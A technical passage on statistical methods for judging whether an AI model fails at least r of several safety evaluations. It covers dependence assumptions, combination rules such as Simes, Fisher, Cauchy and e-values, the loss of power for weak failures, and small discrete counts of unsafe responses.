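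Simes' rule doesn't need this correction if the p-values are independent or have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). To define it, call a set D of possible results non-decreasing if raising any of the p-values never takes a result out of D. An example is the set of all results in which every p-value is above 0.3. PRDS requires that for every such set D and every passed evaluation i,

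$$\Pr\left(\mathbf{p} \in D \mid p_i = x\right)$$

never decreases as x increases, where **p** is the list of all the p-values. Roughly, a better result on one passed evaluation must never make good results on the others less likely.

PRDS holds, for example, when each of four evaluations has 60 prompts of its own, drawn separately, and 40 prompts that it shares with the other three. The model answers each shared prompt once, and an unsafe answer counts against it in all four evaluations. If the model gives few unsafe answers on the first evaluation, it has probably given few on the shared prompts, which can only improve its other three scores.

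PRDS can fail when each unsafe response counts toward only one evaluation. Suppose a grader reads 1,000 responses and files each unsafe one under its main hazard, either violence or privacy. More failures in one category then tend to mean fewer in the other, so the dependence is negative and PRDS doesn't hold. But if the true rate is 5% for each hazard, the correlation is only about −0.05, so the effect on Simes' rule should be small. If a response can count under both hazards, the dependence may well be positive instead.

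When the scores are approximately normal and the tests are one-sided, PRDS holds if no passed evaluation is negatively correlated with any other evaluation. Simes' rule is therefore reasonable for reworded prompts, where we would expect positive correlations, though this is still an assumption. Chen and colleagues think that even the conditions for Simes' rule are unlikely to hold in practice, and point out that independence is often impossible to check from a single set of p-values. With results for each prompt, an evaluator can at least estimate the correlations. If only some evaluations share prompts, a rule that uses these known blocks can do better than one that assumes nothing about dependence.

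### The price of assuming nothing

Other rules besides Bonferroni's are valid under any dependence. Some use averages, which seem a natural way to let all the p-values contribute. To test for at least three failures in the example, we combine the four largest p-values: 0.018, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.64.

Their ordinary average is 0.22, but an average of p-values isn't necessarily a valid p-value. Suppose two p-values are equal unless the first is below 0.1, in which case the second is 0.1 minus the first. Each is still uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as it should be for a model exactly at the tolerance. But their average is 0.05 in 10% of cases, while a valid p-value would be 0.05 or lower in at most 5%. Doubling the average fixes this, and Vovk and Wang explain that no smaller factor works in general. In the original example, twice the average is 0.45.

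This rule has very little power when the model does well on one evaluation, because with four p-values, a single one above 0.1 is enough to prevent rejection at the 5% level. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) lists a randomized version that replaces the factor of 2 with a random one between 1 and 2, but the result here would still be at least 0.22.

Other averages give more weight to small p-values. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product, so it uses the same information as Fisher's rule. For the four p-values it is 0.092. To make it valid under any dependence, Vovk and Wang multiply it by a factor that is 2.66 for four p-values and approaches e, about 2.72, as the number of p-values grows. Dropping the assumption of independence therefore raises the combined p-value from 0.0145 under Fisher's rule to 0.25.

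The harmonic mean leans even more towards small p-values:

$$\frac{k}{1/p_1 + \dots + 1/p_k}.$$

In the example, the harmonic mean of the four p-values is 4/95.2 = 0.042. Vovk and Wang's multiplier for four p-values is 3.22, which raises the result to 0.135. The multiplier grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of p-values.

A different approach is to replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the payoff from staking 1 on a bet against the null. A large payoff is evidence against the null. If the null is true, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20, so such a value allows rejection at the 5% level.

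An average of e-values is always an e-value, however the evaluations depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. For a partial conjunction test, Dey and colleagues average the m − r + 1 smallest e-values. If we calculate the e-values from p-values, the smallest e-values come from the largest p-values, so the test drops the same evaluations as before.

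To turn p-values into e-values, we need a function called a calibrator, which must be decreasing and have an integral of at most 1 between 0 and 1. A simple one is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

The simple calibrator gives 3.73, 2.89, 1.09 and 0.63 for the four p-values. Their average is 2.1, far below 20. Another calibrator from Vovk and Wang's paper, which doesn't require choosing a parameter, gives an average of 1.7. The simple calibrator is one of a family with one parameter, but even if we cheated by picking the best parameter for each p-value separately, the average would be only 2.7.

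Much of the loss comes from converting p-values into e-values, not from averaging them. Vovk and Wang prove that without assumptions about dependence, no other rule that treats all the e-values alike can give a higher value than the average, except when the result is at most 1 and so useless as evidence. An evaluator with the original data can often avoid the conversion by using a likelihood ratio as the e-value. In the evaluation with 11 unsafe responses in 100 and a tolerance of 5%, an evaluator who decided beforehand to bet on a failure rate of 10% would multiply the e-value by 0.10/0.05 = 2 for each unsafe response and by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947 for each safe one. The result is about 16.7, while the simple calibrator gives less than 5 for the same data.

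Even so, rejecting at the 5% level with e-values takes strong evidence. If four evaluations each had 11 unsafe responses, their e-values would average 16.7, below the required 20, but Bonferroni's rule would narrowly reject.

These are the results for at least three failures in the example:

| Rule | Assumption about dependence | p-value at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | independence | 0.0135 |
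| Fisher | independence | 0.0145 |
| Simes | independence or PRDS | 0.060 |
| Bonferroni | none | 0.072 |
| Hommel | none | 0.125 |
| Harmonic mean × 3.22 | none | 0.135 |
| Geometric mean × 2.66 | none | 0.25 |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | none | 0.45 |
| Average e-value of 2.1 | none | 0.48 |

The last p-value is 1 divided by the e-value. Among the rules in the table that assume nothing about dependence, Bonferroni's gives the smallest p-value here. An evaluator who had chosen Rüger's second candidate in advance would have got a p-value of 0.060, valid under any dependence, which is slightly below Bonferroni's but still above 0.05.

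### What the Cauchy and harmonic mean rules guarantee

Two popular rules seem to offer a way out. One is the harmonic mean without a multiplier, which gives 0.042. The other is the Cauchy combination rule, which transforms each p-value, averages the results and turns the average T back into a p-value:

$$T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tan\big(\pi(0.5 - p_i)\big), \qquad p_{\text{Cauchy}} = 0.5 - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

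The four p-values transform to 17.67, 10.58, 1.29 and −0.47. The average of these values, 7.27, gives a p-value of 0.044. Both rules therefore reject at r = 3, but Simes' and Bonferroni's don't. People often describe the two rules that reject as robust to dependence, so an evaluator might be tempted to use them whenever evaluations share prompts.

For the plain harmonic mean, the description is misleading at the 5% level. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* that its false-alarm rate is too high at every level, even when the p-values are independent. The harmonic mean is never larger than Simes' p-value. With independent p-values from a model exactly at the tolerance on every evaluation, Simes' p-value is 0.05 or less exactly 5% of the time, so the harmonic mean must be that small more often. For two independent p-values, the rate is 5.5%. The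 excess grows with the number of p-values, and no constant multiplier corrects it however many there are. Under the worst possible dependence, the rate for four p-values is 3.22 × 5%, about 16%.

For a model exactly at the tolerance, the Cauchy rule has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% whether the k p-values are independent or identical. Each transformed p-value has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averaging independent values doesn't narrow it. The average of k independent Cauchy variables therefore has the same distribution as one of them, and the average of k identical ones trivially does too.

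Between these extremes, the main guarantee applies as the significance level approaches zero. Gui, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence*, and Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests*, derived it independently. They assume only that the joint probabilities of very small p-values settle into a regular pattern near zero, as they do under many common forms of dependence. The ratio of the false-alarm rate to the significance level then approaches 1 for the harmonic mean and 1 or less for the Cauchy rule, so the Cauchy rule is safe in the limit but often conservative.

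This doesn't contradict the 16%. For any one form of dependence, the harmonic mean's false-alarm rate gets close to the significance level as we keep lowering that level. But at a fixed level of 5%, some forms of dependence still make the rate far too high. A geneticist who tests millions of variants at tiny significance levels may be able to rely on the limit, but a safety evaluator who tests at 5% can't assume it applies.

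Ota (2026), in *Fixed-Level Calibration of the Cauchy Combination Test*, studied the Cauchy rule at ordinary levels such as 5% as the number K of one-sided p-values grows. In Ota's model, the test scores are normal, and one shared factor gives every pair the same correlation ρ. An unlucky value of this factor pushes all the scores in the same direction, and its effect on the Cauchy average doesn't disappear even when K is large. The false-alarm rate approaches the correct level only if ρ(log K)³ shrinks to zero. If ρ(log K)³ instead grows without limit while ρ shrinks to zero, the rate rises towards 50%.

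These results are for large K, so they don't imply a false-alarm rate near 50% for four evaluations. But a shared batch of hard prompts would act much like Ota's factor, and the distortion could become serious in a suite with hundreds of evaluations. Ota suggests raising the critical value according to ρ and K and leaving the statistic unchanged.

Dey and colleagues prove only that the Cauchy rule's p-value is approximately valid, assuming that each pair of test statistics is jointly normal. They therefore overstate the result when they list the rule next to Bonferroni's as valid under arbitrary dependence.

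Like Stouffer's rule, the Cauchy rule also gives a result of 1 if any of the p-values it combines is 1. The harmonic mean doesn't have this problem, because a p-value of 1 adds only 1 to the sum of reciprocals. Versions of the Cauchy rule that cut off the negative tail also avoid it. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, one such version had slightly too many false alarms at the 5% level when the p-values were independent, and another, the half-Cauchy rule, corrected for this.

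### When dependence helps

The Cauchy and harmonic mean rules gave smaller p-values than Bonferroni's in the example, but Gui and colleagues prove that they are often no more powerful than Bonferroni's at very small significance levels.

The reason is easiest to see with the harmonic mean. Suppose one of four p-values is 0.00001 and the others are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The reciprocal of the smallest is 100,000 and the other reciprocals add less than 10, so the harmonic mean is almost exactly 4 × 0.00001, which is Bonferroni's p-value. The harmonic mean is clearly smaller than Bonferroni's p-value only when at least two of the p-values are similarly small. In the earlier example, 0.018 and 0.03 are close enough to make a difference.

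How often this happens depends on whether the p-values are asymptotically independent, meaning that once one of them is extremely small, the probability that the other is equally small goes to zero. P-values from normal test scores have this property at any correlation short of perfect, even 0.66. Two equally extreme results then almost never occur together, so the Cauchy and harmonic mean rules behave like Bonferroni's at small significance levels and offer no advantage over it.

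Gui and colleagues find that the newer rules can have more power than Bonferroni's rule in the limit only if two conditions hold. At least two p-values must be about equally likely to be extremely small, and more likely than any of the others, and these p-values must not be asymptotically independent of each other. If both conditions hold, the advantage generally grows as the dependence gets stronger. In one simulation at the 0.5% level, with 100 strongly dependent p-values that all had real effects, the newer rules had power close to 1 at signal strengths where Bonferroni's rule had almost none.

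Whether safety evaluations meet the second condition depends on how the evaluator calculates the p-values. Gui and colleagues give the example of overlapping groups of genes, where each group's p-value can come from its most extreme gene. Suppose two safety evaluations each consist of 20 subtests, ten of which they share, and each evaluation's p-value comes from its most extreme subtest. If one p-value is extremely small, the probability that the other is equally small is about 10/20, because half the time the most extreme subtest is one that both evaluations share. Gui and colleagues' formula gives this probability as the number of shared subtests divided by the number of subtests in the larger evaluation.

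If two evaluations of 100 prompts each are instead scored by simple failure counts, and they share 50 prompts and responses, their scores have a correlation of about 0.5. But each score is a sum of many small contributions and therefore approximately normal, so the p-values are nearly independent when they are very small. The reworded prompts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment also give simple counts. Their dependence is strong enough to make Fisher's rule invalid, but it nearly disappears when the p-values are very small, so the newer rules gain no lasting advantage over Bonferroni's.

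Another option is to keep Fisher's statistic and adjust its reference distribution for the correlations. Gui and colleagues tested such a method on p-values from t-distributed scores and gave it the true correlations, which an evaluator would have to estimate. It still produced too many false alarms at the 0.5% level. At the 5% level, it did well when most of the p-values reflected real effects, but when only a few did, it was sometimes less powerful than Bonferroni's rule.

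The first condition is also harder to meet in a partial conjunction test, because the test drops the r − 1 smallest p-values. The model has to fail at least r + 1 evaluations for two strong failures to remain. If it fails exactly r, even strong dependence may give the Cauchy and harmonic mean rules little or no advantage over Bonferroni's.

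## Why the test seldom rejects when failures are weak

A partial conjunction test can have very little power even when the evaluations are independent. The evaluator has to set the threshold for the least favourable case, in which the model fails r − 1 evaluations overwhelmingly and is exactly at the tolerance on the rest. This threshold is far too strict for a model with several weak failures, which is far from the least favourable case.

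### Two evaluations

The effect is easiest to see with two evaluations and r = 2, where the null hypothesis is that the model fails at most one. All the classical combination rules give the same test in this case, which rejects if both p-values are at most 0.05.

Suppose the model fails the first evaluation by a wide margin and is exactly at the tolerance on the second. The first p-value is practically zero, so the result depends only on the second p-value, which is 0.05 or less 5% of the time. Any higher threshold would raise the false alarm rate for this model above 5%.

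Now suppose the model is exactly at the tolerance on both evaluations. The test rejects only if both p-values are small by chance, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Bogomolov and Heller (2022), in *Replicability Across Multiple Studies*, compare the same two cases and call the test too conservative for anyone who can rule out the first case.

To see what happens in between, we can measure the strength of a failure in standard errors, meaning how far the true failure rate is above the tolerance compared with the sampling noise in the score. With 100 prompts and a tolerance of 5%, one standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a failure of two standard errors is a true rate of about 9.4%. The calculations below assume independent, normally distributed scores, with passed evaluations exactly at the tolerance. Real failure counts are only roughly normal, so the results are a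 guide to what happens in a real suite. This is how often the test rejects:

| Strength of the first failure (standard errors) | Second evaluation exactly at the tolerance | Second failure equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 41% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 83% |
| overwhelming | 5% | 100% |

Every rejection in the middle column is a false alarm. The right-hand column shows power below its first row, because there the model fails both evaluations. Power starts from 0.25% because a model that barely fails both evaluations gives almost the same data as a model exactly at the tolerance on both. A test that almost never rejects for one of these models can't reject often for the other. Liang and colleagues attribute the low power of the standard tests to this link between the null hypothesis and the weak failures just outside it.

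The test's power is below 5% until both failures reach about 0.9 standard errors, which with 100 prompts means a true failure rate of about 7%. An evaluator who ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time would detect such a model more often.

The test loses much of its power by protecting against a single overwhelming failure. If the evaluator knew that the model fails either both evaluations or neither, the test could reject whenever both p-values are at most 0.224, because 0.224 squared is 0.05. Power would rise from 6.7% to 35% for two failures of one standard error, and from 41% to 80% for two failures of two standard errors. But if the model failed only one evaluation, and failed it overwhelmingly, this looser test would have a false-alarm rate of 22%.

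Bogomolov and Heller think researchers should keep the protection, since an effect can realistically exist in only one study. This is at least as realistic for safety evaluations, because a model can easily be very unsafe on one hazard and acceptable on another.

### At least three of ten

The problem gets worse with more evaluations. For ten evaluations, r = 3 and Bonferroni's rule, the construction drops the two smallest p-values and multiplies the third by 8, so the test rejects when the third smallest is at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

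If the model fails two evaluations overwhelmingly and is at the tolerance on the other eight, the false-alarm rate is 4.9%, almost the full 5%. With only one overwhelming failure, the rate is 0.14%. With none, it is about 0.003%, or about one in 35,000 models.

The rate falls so far because the test drops the two smallest p-values and compares the smallest one left with the same threshold in both cases. When the model fails two evaluations overwhelmingly, the dropped p-values come from those failures. The other eight are an ordinary sample from passed evaluations, and the smallest of them is 0.11 on average. When the model passes everything, the two dropped p-values are the smallest of ten only by chance. The smallest one left is then the third smallest of ten, which is 0.27 on average.

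Suppose the model fails exactly three evaluations, each by two standard errors. Testing any one of them separately at the 5% level would detect that failure 64% of the time. The partial conjunction test detects the three failures only 3.8% of the time, which is again below its false-alarm limit.

Power drops from 64% to 3.8% for two reasons. First, all three failures usually have to show up at once, which would happen only 26% of the time even if a p-value of 0.05 were small enough for each. Second, the threshold is 0.00625 instead of 0.05. A failure of two standard errors gives a p-value that small only 31% of the time, and all three do so 3.0% of the time. The rest of the 3.8% comes from cases where one or more evaluations that the model passes give small p-values by chance, making up for a failure that didn't show up.

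Power rises quickly as failures get stronger, reaching 35% at three standard errors and 82% at four. For a given true failure rate, doubling the number of standard errors takes about four times as many prompts, so raising the power from 3.8% at two standard errors to 82% at four would mean roughly quadrupling the size of every evaluation.

The power to detect a third failure also depends on how strong the other two are. If the model fails two evaluations by two standard errors and passes the rest, the test rejects 0.5% of the time, and each rejection is a false alarm. If the model's result on a third evaluation then worsens from exactly at the tolerance to two standard errors above it, the rejection rate rises to 3.8%. When the first two failures are overwhelming, the same change raises the rate from 4.9% to 34%, so the test is about nine times as likely to reject with the same third failure.

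Liang and colleagues consider the least favourable case generally unrealistic because real effects aren't infinitely strong. This is fair for genetics, where most effects are subtle, but safety suites can come fairly close to that case. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, even the best models had failure rates of at least 50% on privacy and impersonation. With 100 prompts and a tolerance of 5%, that is more than 20 standard errors above the tolerance. If a model has r − 1 failures this severe, the test is hardly conservative. The test performs worst when a model is slightly too unsafe in several areas but not severely unsafe in any of them.

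### Changing r, the size of the suite and the number of failures

The evaluator chooses r, and a lower value makes rejection much easier. Bogomolov and Heller explain that the null hypothesis gets larger as r increases, since every model that fails fewer than two evaluations also fails fewer than three. The test therefore has to avoid false alarms for more models. The next table is for a model that fails exactly three of ten evaluations, all equally strongly, using Bonferroni's rule:

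| Strength of each failure (standard errors) | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (passes everything) | 4.9% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 19% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 64% | 23% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 96% | 76% | 35% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

When a model has three failures of two standard errors each, the evaluator can usually show that it fails at least one evaluation, but only occasionally that it fails two. We should therefore expect a lower confidence bound of one.

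Adding evaluations that the model passes also lowers the power. When r = 3 and the model has three failures of two standard errors each, the power is 26% with three evaluations, 7.7% with six, 3.8% with ten and 1.6% with twenty. Each extra evaluation makes Bonferroni's threshold stricter and seldom contributes a small p-value. So an evaluator who wants to show at least r failures shouldn't include hazards on which failure is implausible, but must choose the evaluations before seeing the results.

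More failures than the claim requires help a lot, because the test no longer needs all of them to show up. With ten evaluations, r = 3 and failures of two standard errors, the power is:

- 3.8% if the model fails three evaluations
- 10% if it fails four
- 19% if it fails five
- 38% if it fails seven
- 64% if it fails all ten.

If the model fails all ten evaluations, a test of whether it fails all ten has only 1.1% power. The test is most likely to reject when r is much smaller than the true number of failures.

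In a large suite, the evaluator might set r as a share of the evaluations, for example to show that the model fails more than a quarter of them. *FissionGuard* (Wei, Bao and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests whether more than a given share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage carry a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a language model can leave in its text. Each token has its own p-value, and with the default share of 25%, the test drops the smallest quarter of the p-values.

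With Stouffer's rule, a test like this can lose power as the number of evaluations grows. Suppose the model fails every evaluation with the same strength, and r is just over a quarter of the total. Dropping the smallest quarter of the p-values removes the highest quarter of the z-scores, which lowers the average of the rest by about 0.42. If each failure is weaker than 0.42 standard errors, the remaining z-scores are negative on average. Stouffer's rule adds them up, so as the number of evaluations grows, its p-value approaches 1 and its power approaches zero, even though the model fails every evaluation. At r = 1, where the test drops nothing, the power would approach 100%. Wei and colleagues prove that their test's power approaches 100% for long passages, but their proof assumes, among other conditions, that the signal is strong enough.

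### Changing the combination rule

The test's power also depends on the rule used to combine the p-values. Dickhaus, Heller and colleagues (2021) divide these rules into two broad types in *A procedure for multiple testing of partial conjunction hypotheses*. Quantile-based rules such as Bonferroni's use particular p-values from the sorted list, while sum-based rules such as Fisher's add up the evidence from all of them.

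The difference affects how small the p-values must be for the test to reject. With ten evaluations and r = 3, eight p-values remain after the two smallest are dropped. The table gives the largest p-value that leads to rejection at the 5% level in two situations. In the first, one of the eight is small and the other seven are 0.5, a typical result for a model at the tolerance. In the second, all eight are equal.

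| Rule | One small p-value, seven at 0.5 | Eight equal p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| Simes | 0.00625 | 0.05 |
| Fisher | 0.00025 | 0.19 |
| Stouffer | 0.0000016 | 0.28 |

With Simes' rule, a single strong failure is enough to reject, because the other p-values can't dilute it. Fisher's sum also includes the seven uninformative results, so the same failure needs a p-value 25 times smaller. Fisher's rule has the advantage when there are eight moderate failures, and can reject when all eight p-values are 0.19, even though none is close to significant by itself.

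*Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021) makes the same distinction for tests of the global null, where Bonferroni's rule needs only one very strong signal. Bogomolov and Heller give an example with several weak signals instead. Three studies each have a p-value of 0.09, and the question is whether at least two of the effects are real. Fisher's rule gives 0.047, which is significant at the 0.05 level even though no single study is. Simes' rule gives 0.09 and Bonferroni's 0.18. In their other example, the p-values are 0.00001, 0.2 and 0.4. Fisher's p-value for at least two effects is then 0.28, because the construction drops the smallest p-value.

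The power of Bonferroni's and Stouffer's rules is easy to compare if the model has two overwhelming failures, which the construction always drops. Suppose the model also fails a third evaluation by three standard errors and is exactly at the tolerance on the other seven. Bonferroni's rule then has a power of 71% and Stouffer's 28%. If the model instead fails all eight of these evaluations by one standard error, Bonferroni's power is 43% and Stouffer's is 88%.

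The test remains conservative even with pooled evidence. If a model is exactly at the tolerance on all ten evaluations, Fisher's rule rejects at r = 3 about 0.08% of the time. That is almost 30 times as often as Bonferroni's rule, but only a sixtieth of the 5% that the test allows.

### Simulations of the standard tests

Wang and Owen simulated eight studies, three with a sample size of 100, three with 500 and two with 1,000. The version of Stouffer's rule that gave larger studies more weight could beat Fisher's when four or six effects were real. Wang and Owen used two-sided p-values to make the comparison fair, and they expect the weighted rule to gain even more with one-sided ones. Since safety evaluations use one-sided p-values, weighting evaluations by their number of prompts could be worthwhile if they differ a lot in size and the evaluator expects widespread failures.

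Hoang and Dickhaus (2021) also compared rules by simulation in *Combining independent p-values in replicability analysis*. Stouffer's rule worked well for weak signals when the p-values of the true nulls were uniformly distributed, as they are for a model exactly at the tolerance. A rule based on the smallest remaining p-value worked well when only a few p-values provided the evidence. Dickhaus and colleagues nevertheless use Fisher's rule in their own method, citing this comparison and Benjamini and Heller's original paper as evidence that Fisher's rule has good power for a wide range of signals.

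That is a reasonable argument for Fisher's rule when the evaluations are independent and the safety evaluator knows little about the likely pattern of failures. Bogomolov and Heller point out that the best choice of rule depends mainly on how many of the effects are real, which is what the test is meant to determine.

Liang and colleagues used simulations to measure how much power the standard tests lose because they are conservative. They used three hypotheses and tried every combination of r and the number of real effects in which at least r effects were real, with all the real effects equally strong. Each result came from 5,000 simulated data sets. They compared Fisher's and Simes' rules with an idealized test that used the true sizes of the r − 1 strongest effects, which no real evaluator knows, to keep its false-alarm rate at exactly 5% for every model in the null. The standard tests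 had less power than the idealized test when effects were weak and therefore already hard to detect, but the difference largely disappeared when effects were strong.

### Why a better rule doesn't solve the problem

Wang and Owen prove that no monotone test can avoid this loss by combining the p-values differently. A test is monotone if lowering a p-value never turns a rejection into a non-rejection. For any valid monotone test, some test built from groups of m − r + 1 evaluations, like the ones in their proof of validity, is at least as powerful whatever the true failure rates are. The theorem assumes that the p-values are independent or have the PRDS property, and that failures can be arbitrarily strong.

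The test is conservative for weak failures because its false-alarm rate is limited to 5% in the least favourable case, where the failures are overwhelming. If a model's two weak failures became overwhelming and its other results stayed the same, the two p-values would fall to practically zero, and a monotone test that rejected before would still reject. So the test can't reject more often for weak failures than for overwhelming ones.

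Tests that aren't monotone can be more powerful, but some of them are absurd. For two hypotheses and r = 2, Wang and Owen construct one that rejects when both p-values are at most 0.05 and also when both are at least 0.95. Whatever one p-value is, at most 5% of the possible values of the other lead to rejection, so the test is valid if the p-values of true nulls are uniformly distributed. It is also more powerful than the usual test. Wang and Owen don't recommend using such tests, which in their plotted examples gain power only where power is near or below the significance level.

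This test wouldn't be valid for safety evaluations. A model that never gives an unsafe response has a p-value of 1 on both evaluations, so we would conclude from the test that it fails both.

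## Evaluations whose own tests are conservative

The power calculations so far have assumed that a base p-value can take any value between 0 and 1 and that passed evaluations are exactly at the tolerance. Real safety evaluations seldom meet these assumptions. Counts of unsafe responses are whole numbers, often very small, and a model may be much safer than the tolerance on most hazards. Both make the base p-values too large before any rule combines them.

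### Small counts

Suppose an evaluation has 200 responses and a tolerance of 1%, so a model exactly at the tolerance gives two unsafe responses on average. The middle column shows the p-values from the exact binomial test used so far, and the right-hand column shows an alternative, explained below.

| Unsafe responses out of 200 | p-value | mid-p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
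| 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.0043 | 0.0027 |

Five unsafe responses give a p-value just above 5%, so the test needs at least six to reject the null. A model exactly at the tolerance produces six or more only 1.6% of the time, less than a third of the 5% false alarm rate the test allows. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) points out that the p-value of a binomial test averages more than 0.5 under the null, and here it averages 0.60.

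Conservative p-values make the combined test conservative too. Fisher's chi-squared distribution, for example, is exact only for continuous p-values, and *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (2025) warns that treating discrete data as continuous can work badly when events are rare. To conclude that a model fails at least three of ten evaluations, Bonferroni's rule needs a third smallest p-value of at most 0.00625, so at least three evaluations must each have seven or more unsafe responses. Even in the least favourable case, the false-alarm rate is then 3.4%, compared with 4.9% for continuous p-values.

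If the model's true failure rate is 3%, three times the tolerance, a single evaluation gives six or more unsafe responses 56% of the time and seven or more 39% of the time. A model with this failure rate on exactly three of the ten evaluations, and at the tolerance on the others, fails the partial conjunction test only 7% of the time. The normal approximation used for the earlier power tables gives 28%, so the power values in those tables are too high when failures are this rare.

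Power increases with more responses, though not steadily. With 262 responses, six unsafe ones are still enough to reject at the 5% level, and a single test has just under 80% power. With 263, the test needs seven to reject, and its power falls to 68%. Power first reaches 80% at 301 responses. At Bonferroni's stricter level, a single evaluation needs 491 responses to reach 80%.

Even that isn't enough for the partial conjunction test, because three evaluations with 80% power each will all detect a failure only 51% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting exactly three failures, the evaluator needs about 700 responses per evaluation. Nobody knows beforehand which evaluations the model fails, so the whole suite needs about 7,000 responses.

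### How rare real failures are

A true rate of 3% is not extreme. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran each of 90 safety prompts 100 times on several models at temperature 0. The harmful share of each model's 9,000 responses was 5.4% for Gemma 3N E4B and 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open-weight models.

If these were the true rates and the tolerance were 1%, an evaluator could detect Gemma's failure with about 80% power from 80 independent responses. Detecting GPT-OSS-20B's failure with the same power would take nearly 10,000. Benchmarks often run each prompt only one to three times, and if a model fails on a prompt 1.3% of the time, three attempts will show no failure 96% of the time.

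The definition of an unsafe response can matter more than the sample size. Counting failures to refuse and incoherent answers as well raises the rate for GPT-OSS-20B from 1.3% to 7.8%, so at a 5% tolerance the model would pass under the narrower definition and fail under the broader one. The sampling temperature matters too. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a companion paper, reports that the broadly defined failure rate on a set of calibration prompts rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. The evaluator has to fix both choices before calculating any p-value.

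Repeating 90 prompts to get 9,000 responses may provide much less information than the number of responses suggests. If the claim is only about those 90 prompts, and the model answers independently each time, the binomial test is valid. It is even more conservative than usual when a few prompts account for most of the failures. If the claim is about all prompts of the same kind, the sample is the 90 prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between two answers to the same prompt, the 9,000 responses carry about as much information as 180 prompts answered once, and a binomial test on all 9,000 would produce far too many false alarms.

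### Mid-p-values and randomised p-values

The ordinary p-value counts the full probability of the observed result. The mid-p-value counts half of it:

$$p_{\text{mid}} = \Pr(X > x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(X = x),$$

where x is the observed number of unsafe responses and X is the number from a model exactly at the tolerance. Five unsafe responses out of 200 now give 0.034, so the test rejects. Its power at a true rate of 3% rises from 56% to 72%, and its false-alarm rate becomes 5.2%, slightly above the limit.

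The excess can be much larger. With 100 responses and a tolerance of 0.1%, a single unsafe response has a mid-p-value of 0.0499, so a test at the 5% level flags the model. A model exactly at the tolerance produces at least one unsafe response 9.5% of the time. This is close to the worst case, because mid-p-values never more than double the stated false-alarm rate. Agresti and Gottard, quoted in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011), still think it more sensible to have an actual error rate near the stated one than to use the traditional exact test. That may be reasonable for one evaluation, but a partial conjunction test whose false-alarm rate must be at most 5% can't simply replace exact p-values with mid-p-values.

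Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, found a way to use them without losing the guarantee. They put k independent mid-p-values into Fisher's statistic, −2 times the sum of the logarithms, and replace the chi-squared probability with a bound. For a statistic t of at least 2k, the combined p-value is

$$\exp\left(k - \frac{t}{2} - k\ln\frac{2k}{t}\right).$$

Lower mid-p-values never raise this bound, and a model that is safer than the tolerance tends to have higher mid-p-values than one exactly at the tolerance. The rule therefore meets the conditions for a partial conjunction test if the evaluations are independent.

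Whether the bound improves on Fisher's rule with ordinary p-values depends on how coarse the counts are. Suppose eight evaluations remain after dropping the smallest p-values, each with one unsafe response out of 200 and a tolerance of 0.1%. Fisher's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.038, and the bound gives 0.023. Ordinary p-values do better when the tolerance is 1% and each evaluation has four unsafe responses, since Fisher's rule then gives 0.013 and the bound gives 0.020.

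A randomised p-value replaces the half in the formula with a random number between 0 and 1. For five unsafe responses, it falls between 0.016 and 0.052 and is at most 0.05 about 95% of the time. The false-alarm rate is then exactly 5% for a model at the tolerance, and every combination rule for independent p-values remains valid, including inside a partial conjunction test. However, two evaluators with identical data can reach opposite verdicts. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues quote an early proponent of the method, who admitted in 1950 that most people would find the extra randomness "repugnant".

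Hoang and Dickhaus (2019), in *Randomized p-values for multiple testing and their application in replicability analysis*, randomise the partial conjunction p-value itself, to counter its conservatism for models well inside the null. With continuous scores, ten evaluations and r = 3, their method divides the p-value by 0.996, which changes almost nothing, if at least three observed failure rates are above the tolerance. Otherwise it replaces the p-value with a random number, so a model with no bad scores would be flagged as failing 5% of the time. Hoang and Dickhaus call randomised p-values "not suitable for the final decision making" and use them instead to estimate what share of many partial conjunction nulls are true, where the randomness largely averages out.

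### Models far safer than the tolerance

The second problem would exist even with continuous p-values. The test calculates its p-value as if the model's failure rate equaled the tolerance, so a model whose true rate is far lower usually gets a p-value near 1.

The earlier example has ten evaluations with 200 responses each, a tolerance of 1% and r = 3. Two evaluations have extreme p-values, which the construction drops, and two more have seven unsafe responses each. If the remaining six have two unsafe responses each, as we would expect from a model at the tolerance, Fisher's rule gives a p-value of 0.031 and rejects. If those six have no unsafe responses, the p-value is 0.15 and the rule doesn't reject, because the clean results on six hazards offset the evidence from the two evaluations with seven unsafe responses.

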